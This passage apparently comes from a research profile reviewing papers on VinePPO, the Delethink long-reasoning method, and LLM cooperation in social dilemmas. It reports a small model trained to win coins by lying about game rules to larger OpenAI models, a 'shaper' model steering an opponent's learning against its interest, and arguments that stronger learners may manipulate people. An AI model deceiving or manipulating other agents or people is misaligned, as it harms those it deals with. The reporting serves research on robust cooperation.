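VinePPO performed best in all four cases. The comparison with PPO is clean because the two differ only in how they estimate values, and VinePPO used settings the researchers had tuned for PPO. At the same training accuracy, VinePPO also scored higher than PPO on test problems, so it generalised better.

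The extra sampling made each training step up to five times slower for RhoMath, the smaller model, and up to twice as slow for DeepSeekMath. But VinePPO needed far fewer training steps to reach PPO's best score on MATH, about a ninth as many for RhoMath and just over a third for DeepSeekMath. Measured in hours on the same hardware, it reached that score 3.0 times as fast with RhoMath and 1.5 times as fast with DeepSeekMath. Even with one restart per reasoning step, VinePPO beat PPO on MATH with RhoMath, by 19.9% to 18.1%.

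Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that poor value networks may explain why simpler methods such as GRPO do so well without one. Their results only partly support this, since PPO, which uses a value network, beat GRPO in all four cases, and by more than six points with DeepSeekMath on MATH. Even a value network that can hardly rank the next steps seems to help training, perhaps by roughly estimating whether a solution is leading to a correct answer.

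### DeepSeek-R1 and the length of reasoning

DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1, the first highly capable reasoning model with public chains of thought. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) examines those chains in detail. Aghajohari, Kazemnejad and Reddy are among its 17 authors. The journal version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The paper's statement of contributions credits Aghajohari with designing, running and writing up experiments on token budgets, which are limits on the length of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 struggled to keep to a budget stated in the prompt. In a small trial, the researchers trained a model with rewards for staying within its budget and found a trade-off between keeping to the budget and accuracy.

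Other parts of the study show that each problem had a best range of reasoning lengths, and that chains beyond it were much less accurate. DeepSeek-R1 often went back over approaches it had already tried, and it sometimes produced nonsense when its context grew very long.

### The Markovian Thinker

Long reasoning takes a lot of computation because of attention, the part of a language model that relates each new token to every earlier one. A chain of $n$ tokens needs about $n^2/2$ of these comparisons, so tripling the length multiplies their number by nine. Long chains also take a lot of memory, because the model stores data about every token in its context. For a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, a chain of a million tokens fills the memory of an H100, a graphics processor that many AI laboratories use.

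*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) introduced Delethink, a method that lets a model reason at length but limits how much of its reasoning it can read at once. Most earlier work tried to shorten the chain of thought instead. The title refers to Markov processes, in which the future depends only on the present state. An ordinary chain of thought technically qualifies, but its state is everything the model has written so far, which keeps growing. Delethink keeps the state at a fixed size. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and Kazemnejad are equal first authors, and the paper appeared at ICLR in 2026.

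Delethink divides the reasoning into chunks. In the first, the model reads the question and writes up to $C$ tokens. If it hasn't finished, Delethink deletes everything except the question and the last $m$ tokens. (In practice it also keeps the first hundred tokens, which may contain a plan.) The model reads what is left and writes up to $C-m$ new tokens, and this repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit of $I$ chunks. The most it can write is

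$$C+(I-1)(C-m).$$

The main experiments used $C=8\text{K}$, $m=4\text{K}$ and $I=5$, where K stands for a thousand tokens. The first chunk provides 8K tokens and the other four provide 4K each, totaling 24K. At each boundary, Delethink also clears the stored data and has the model reprocess the last $m$ tokens, so the only information the model keeps from the deleted text is what those tokens state.

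The cost now grows in proportion to the length. Each full chunk involves 8K tokens, half of them carried over, and so needs about 32 million comparisons. Raising $I$ to 23 gives a budget of 96K. Ignoring the question itself, the totals are:

| Most tokens the model can write | Chunks | Comparisons, ordinary reasoning | Comparisons, Delethink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24K | 5 | 288 million | 160 million |
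| 96K | 23 | 4,608 million | 736 million |

Reasoning for four times as long normally requires 16 times as many comparisons, and under five times as many with Delethink. But Delethink processes most tokens twice, once when the model writes them and again when it carries them over. The rest of the network repeats its work for those tokens, and for a small model this extra work outweighs the saving in attention until chains reach about 32K tokens.

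Training follows the usual pattern. If the final answer is correct, the update makes the tokens in every chunk more likely. This rewards the model for putting whatever it will need later into the last $m$ tokens, although nobody shows it how. Aghajohari and colleagues contrast this with InftyThink, an earlier method in which a model learns from a specially written dataset how to summarise its reasoning at intervals.

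They computed advantages with GRPO "for simplicity", although they named VinePPO's method as an option. Every token in a chain of up to 24K tokens therefore gets the same credit, a practice that Kazemnejad and Aghajohari had criticised a year earlier. The compute required is an obvious obstacle to combining the two methods. If a chain of 24K tokens had 240 steps, nine restarts from each step, averaging 12K tokens, would produce about 26 million tokens, over a thousand times the length of the original chain. Restarting from fewer points would take less compute but give coarser credit.

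### Results of training with Delethink

Aghajohari and colleagues trained R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, on about 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. One version used Delethink and another used ordinary reasoning, both with a 24K-token budget. They tuned the settings for ordinary training and reused them for Delethink, which if anything favours the ordinary version.

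The Delethink model did slightly better than the ordinary model on three sets of competition problems, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, and matched or narrowly beat it on PhD-level science questions and programming. A third model with ordinary reasoning and a budget of only 8K scored 5.5% lower than Delethink, so the additional reasoning mattered. The ICLR version of the paper says the two 24K models performed the same, which is the safer reading. The reported margins of error cover repeated answers from one trained model, and a second training run could differ by more.

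At 24K, Delethink cut the time for a training step by a modest 13%, from 248.5 seconds to 215. It generated 8,500 tokens per second on each processor, against 6,000 for ordinary reasoning, which the ICLR version reports as 40% faster with 70% less memory. But generating text is only part of a step, and updating the model took slightly longer, 80 seconds against 70.

Delethink saves much more compute on longer reasoning chains. For chains that average 96K tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 H100-months with Delethink and 27 with ordinary reasoning. An H100-month is one H100 processor running for a month. They based these estimates on the time taken by single training steps at different lengths and did not carry out both runs in full.

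They trained a Delethink model with a 96K budget by training the 24K model for another 150 steps on harder problems. It solved 49% of AIME 2024. Its solutions averaged 36K tokens on that test and 42K on AIME 2025. This shows that the method works at such lengths, but the chains were less than half as long as those assumed in the cost estimate, so the saving on this run would have been smaller than the estimated 27 to 7.

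The Delethink model also kept improving when the researchers let it run past its training length. Its accuracy rose up to a budget of 128K tokens, and it solved a few AIME 2025 problems only after about 140K. The ordinary model's accuracy levelled off at around 24K. These results are compatible with the finding that DeepSeek-R1's longest chains were its least accurate. A larger budget leaves finished solutions unchanged and gives unfinished ones more tokens, so accuracy can rise even if most very long chains fail.

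Much of this improvement seems to come from the deletion rather than the training. When Aghajohari and colleagues applied Delethink to the model they had trained in the ordinary way, it too improved beyond 24K, by nearly 4%. They suspect a model that never has more than 8K tokens in its context keeps reasoning as if it had plenty of room left. The improvement disappeared with 16K chunks.

### Models without Delethink training

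Delethink also works on models not trained to use it. With 8K-token chunks, the R1-Distill models, at 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, performed about as well as with ordinary reasoning. The smallest gained 9% on AIME 2024 when it could reason for up to 128K tokens. Alibaba's larger Qwen3 30B needed 16K chunks to match its usual performance. The 2025 version of the paper also includes results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which came close to its usual performance with 16K chunks but fell behind with 8K. The researchers lacked the computing budget to train models of this size, so they base their case that Delethink training will scale on these tests.

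If untrained models can already continue from the last few thousand tokens, training can't be the main reason that R1-Distill still worked after the deletions. Aghajohari and colleagues tentatively suggest that human reasoning is roughly Markovian, since people write down the results they need next, and that language models have learned this pattern from human text. They also suggest that models may reason better in short contexts because most of their initial training uses short texts. Training matters more when the chunks are small. With 2K chunks, R1-Distill 1.5B started far behind the 8K version and improved steadily, but never caught up.

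The deletions may affect which problems a model solves even when its score stays the same. Qwen3 solved 138 of the science questions with each method, but it solved about 11% only with Delethink and another 11% only with ordinary reasoning. Some of that difference may be chance, since the answers vary between attempts.

The researchers looked for a task on which Delethink would fail and chose crosswords, because a solver must remember every word already in the grid. The untrained models did about as well as usual on 7×7 puzzles but worse on 14×14 puzzles. Aghajohari and colleagues explain that the grid and its entries can exceed the $m$ tokens that survive each deletion. Yet a 14×14 grid has only 196 squares, which would fit into a few hundred tokens, while $m$ was several thousand. The models may instead be failing to copy the grid out again before Delethink removes it. Training could plausibly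 teach them to do so, but the researchers tested only untrained models on crosswords.

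## Cooperation among language-model agents, and public statements about AI

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, a paper from November 2025, brings together Aghajohari's work on games and on language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play social dilemmas and used Advantage Alignment to keep them from becoming exploitative. Dereck Piche and Mohammed Muqeeth are equal first authors, and Aghajohari is third, ahead of Duque, Michael Noukhovitch and Courville. Aghajohari's page in Mila's directory dates the paper's acceptance by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* to 3 November 2026.

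### Three games

The experiments used three games of ten rounds each. One is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs in the first table above. In Split No-Comm, two players see how much each values some items, and each proposes how many to keep. Trust-and-Split, which the paper introduces, hides the values and lets the players talk.

In each round of Trust-and-Split, two players get private hands of rock, paper or scissors, which always differ, and have ten coins to split. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other, but neither knows who has won. Each sends the other a message, which may be a lie, and then both claim a number of coins at the same time. Before the next round, both players see the hands and the claims, so they can detect a lie and punish it.

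Suppose Alice has rock and Bob has scissors. If they are honest and cooperative, Alice claims all ten coins and earns 100, while Bob claims none and earns nothing. In other rounds Bob has the winning hand, so each averages 50. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5. The average payoffs are below, with the row player's first.

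| | Other player claims coins only with the winning hand | Other player always claims all ten |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims coins only with the winning hand** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Always claims all ten** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

Greed always pays, but only just. It gains the greedy player 2.5 a round and costs the other player 25.

### Ordinary training makes the models greedy

Ordinary reinforcement learning still finds that small gain. Piche and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, with each model playing against itself. All the models became greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully and then claimed all the coins.

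According to the paper's abstract, this happens "despite cooperative priors", a description that fits the prisoner's dilemma best. In that game, every model at first earned more than greedy players do, then drifted towards defection. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players, but Llama and Gemma started badly and went straight to greedy play.

A greedy model can also exploit a much larger one. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights they kept fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to take more than its share, sometimes by lying about the rules of rock-paper-scissors. When it had scissors and its opponent had rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and spent its reasoning on arithmetic. A single run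 against GPT-5 nano had the same result after about 150 steps. Both OpenAI models ran at low reasoning effort, and a little more reasoning might well have exposed such a lie. Neither model is close to the best models of late 2026.

### Adapting Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment needs both players' advantages at every step to calculate its extra term. In the earlier experiments, these came from neural networks that estimated values. For language models, Piche and colleagues treat everything a player writes in one turn as a single move and give every token in it the same credit.

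They also replace the value networks with a group-relative baseline, an idea they take from GRPO. The model plays $K$ games that share the same random events, such as the hands in Trust-and-Split. A player's advantage in round $t$ of game $k$ is then

$$A_t^{(k)} = G_t^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\neq k} G_t^{(m)},$$

where $G_t^{(k)}$ is the discounted reward the player collects from that round to the end of the game. A player with losing hands earns little however well it plays, and comparing games with identical hands removes this element of luck.

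The comparison is still rough because the games in a group have different histories by round seven. The baseline for a game in which trust broke down early may therefore come from games in which it held. Restarting several games from the same position in round seven, as VinePPO does with partial solutions, would give a more accurate estimate but take far more computation.

The last addition is a store of older versions of the agent, which serve as some of its opponents during training. Best Response Shaping similarly trained its detective against past agents. Piche and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to see which ones matter, running each variant three times. The table shows average rewards.

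| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No older opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No group-relative baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the Advantage Alignment term, every run became greedy. The other two parts each mattered in only one game. The baseline was essential in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands and free conversation make rewards noisy, but made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no random events to share. Older opponents were essential in Split No-Comm but had no effect on the average in Trust-and-Split.

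The method also needs a suitable weight $\beta$ on the extra term, and the researchers chose a different one for each game (0.5, 1 and 2). The agents turn greedy if the weight is too low, and can exploit the extra term if it is too high. The term multiplies the agent's past advantages by the opponent's present one, and the product of two negative numbers is positive, so an agent can raise the term by playing badly itself.

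### How the trained agents behave

The main results come from eight training runs of Qwen2.5 7B in each game. In Split No-Comm, the cooperative and greedy opponents follow fixed rules. Trust-and-Split involves conversation, so the researchers trained its opponents with GRPO. They trained the greedy opponents on their own reward and the cooperative ones on the sum of both players' rewards.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
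|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment against greedy | 82.0 to 86.5 | 26.2 to 30.0 |
| Cooperative against greedy | 68.3 to 141.7 | 17.5 to 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment against cooperative | 134 to 102.7 | 44.9 to 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment agents earned much more when playing each other than greedy agents did, and they lost little to greedy opponents. In one Trust-and-Split game, an agent responded to a greedy claim by making one itself, then returned to cooperating once its opponent cooperated.

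In both games, the averages include two runs out of eight in which the method failed and the agents ended up greedy. If those two runs scored what greedy agents score, the other six averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, close to the most that two players can average, which is about 128 and 50.

The failed runs also affect the last row of the table, where the agents seem to exploit cooperative partners. Excluding those runs by the same reasoning reduces the gap in Split No-Comm to about 131 against 114. In Trust-and-Split, both sides are then at about 43, so the failed runs may account for all of the apparent exploitation there.

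Piche and colleagues then trained new GRPO agents to beat frozen Advantage Alignment agents. The new agents failed to exploit the frozen ones and learned to cooperate instead, because cooperation earned the most against an opponent that reciprocates. This is good evidence of robustness, since agents trained in the same way had beaten GPT-OSS-120B. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

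### How far the results reach

All the successes are with Qwen2.5 models. When the researchers tried Olmo 3 7B on Trust-and-Split with their Qwen settings, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model's output became malformed. They did not retune the settings, so the method may still work on Olmo. They also did not apply it to models close to the size of GPT-OSS-120B, and a single Trust-and-Split run with a 7-billion-parameter model already took about 48 hours on an H100.

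All three games have two players, although Advantage Alignment had earlier worked with seven players in Commons Harvest. The method still needs the other player's rewards during training, but a trained agent can play without them.

It is also uncertain how the agents would behave with unfamiliar partners, because the tests paired them with fixed rules or other trained models, not with people. Conversation may make new partners harder to handle. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperative models earned only 17.5 against greedy ones, although claiming all the coins with a winning hand and none otherwise would have earned an average of 25. Perhaps the two sets of models, which had trained separately, misread each other's messages. Piche and colleagues also found that behaviour could depend on the format used to request an action.

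### Shaping an opponent that is still learning

A month earlier, in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had asked whether one language model can steer what another learns. The conference version appeared at ICLR in 2026. Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, while Garcia Segura and colleagues mainly tested how far a shaping agent can influence its opponent, whether the effect is beneficial or harmful.

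In its method, ShapeLLM, an ordinary learner updates its policy after every 20-round game, while the shaper updates only after five games, to maximise its total reward over all of them. The shaper's prompt also includes a running count of past outcomes. The shaper can therefore learn to accept a loss in one game if that changes how the opponent plays the next. Unlike Advantage Alignment, ShapeLLM needs no estimate of the opponent's advantages.

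In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 point each per round. The shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. The opponent could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so the shaper had taught it to act against its own interest. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further.

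ShapeLLM can also produce cooperation. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can play safe and hunt a hare alone. Ordinary learners settled on hares in 90% of runs and earned an average of 1.30, while with a shaper both players earned about 3.96. In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues got mutual cooperation only by changing the shaper's payoffs to make it the shaper's best outcome, whereas Advantage Alignment reached cooperation with the original payoffs.

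The experiments used a single 2-billion-parameter model, which chose each move with one token and could not talk to its opponent. They still point to a gap in the evidence for Advantage Alignment. Piche and colleagues froze their agents before training others to exploit them, so the frozen agents could not learn bad habits from their opponents. Neither paper tests whether a shaper could exploit an Advantage Alignment agent that is still learning.

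### What Aghajohari has said about AI

Aghajohari's only broad personal statement about AI is on the homepage, where, after describing work on reinforcement learning and likelihood models, Aghajohari writes that combining them "will be the key to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Likelihood models, which include diffusion models and language models, learn to give real data a high probability. The prediction fits how reasoning models are now usually made, by training a language model on text and then applying reinforcement learning. Aghajohari gives no argument for the prediction and no date for AGI.

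The homepage also says that VinePPO "fixed" the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning for language models. This claim is too strong, since *The Markovian Thinker* later returned to GRPO.

The remark that ordinary reinforcement learning "fails badly" in general-sum games is easier to support. In *Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness*, their slides for the LOQA presentation at ICLR, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) write that reinforcement learning has beaten professional players in games of pure conflict and cooperated with them in games of pure cooperation, but fails in a general-sum game with only two actions. The slides end with four open problems: more than two players, opponents whose rewards are unknown, continuous actions, and more complex environments. Advantage Alignment has since made progress on all of these except unknown rewards.

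Searches of talks, interviews, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and open letters found no personal statement by Aghajohari on alignment, AI risk or governance, though posts on X under the handle maghajohari may contain some. Aghajohari's Hugging Face profile lists only research interests. In VentureBeat's *New Markovian Thinking technique unlocks a path to million token AI*, Kazemnejad is the co-author who discusses the work's wider purpose, calling very long reasoning a necessary step towards scientific discovery.

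The co-authored papers give reasons for caring about conflict between AI systems. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* warns that assistants and autonomous vehicles could come into conflict because each pursues its own interests. Piche and colleagues expect agents with conflicting goals to meet more often, and they argue that publishing their "toy exploit" of OpenAI's models will do more good than harm in the long run. These are team positions, so they don't show how much weight Aghajohari personally gives to such risks.

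The LessWrong post *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, by another writer, discusses the safety implications at more length. It argues that agents of similar ability have good reason to cooperate, but that a stronger learner may exploit a weaker one, including a person. As evidence, it describes a 2020 experiment in which Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained agents on a simulation of human learners and then had them play against real people. An agent with a selfish goal learned to build trust and then betray it, while one with a fairness goal steered people towards equal outcomes.
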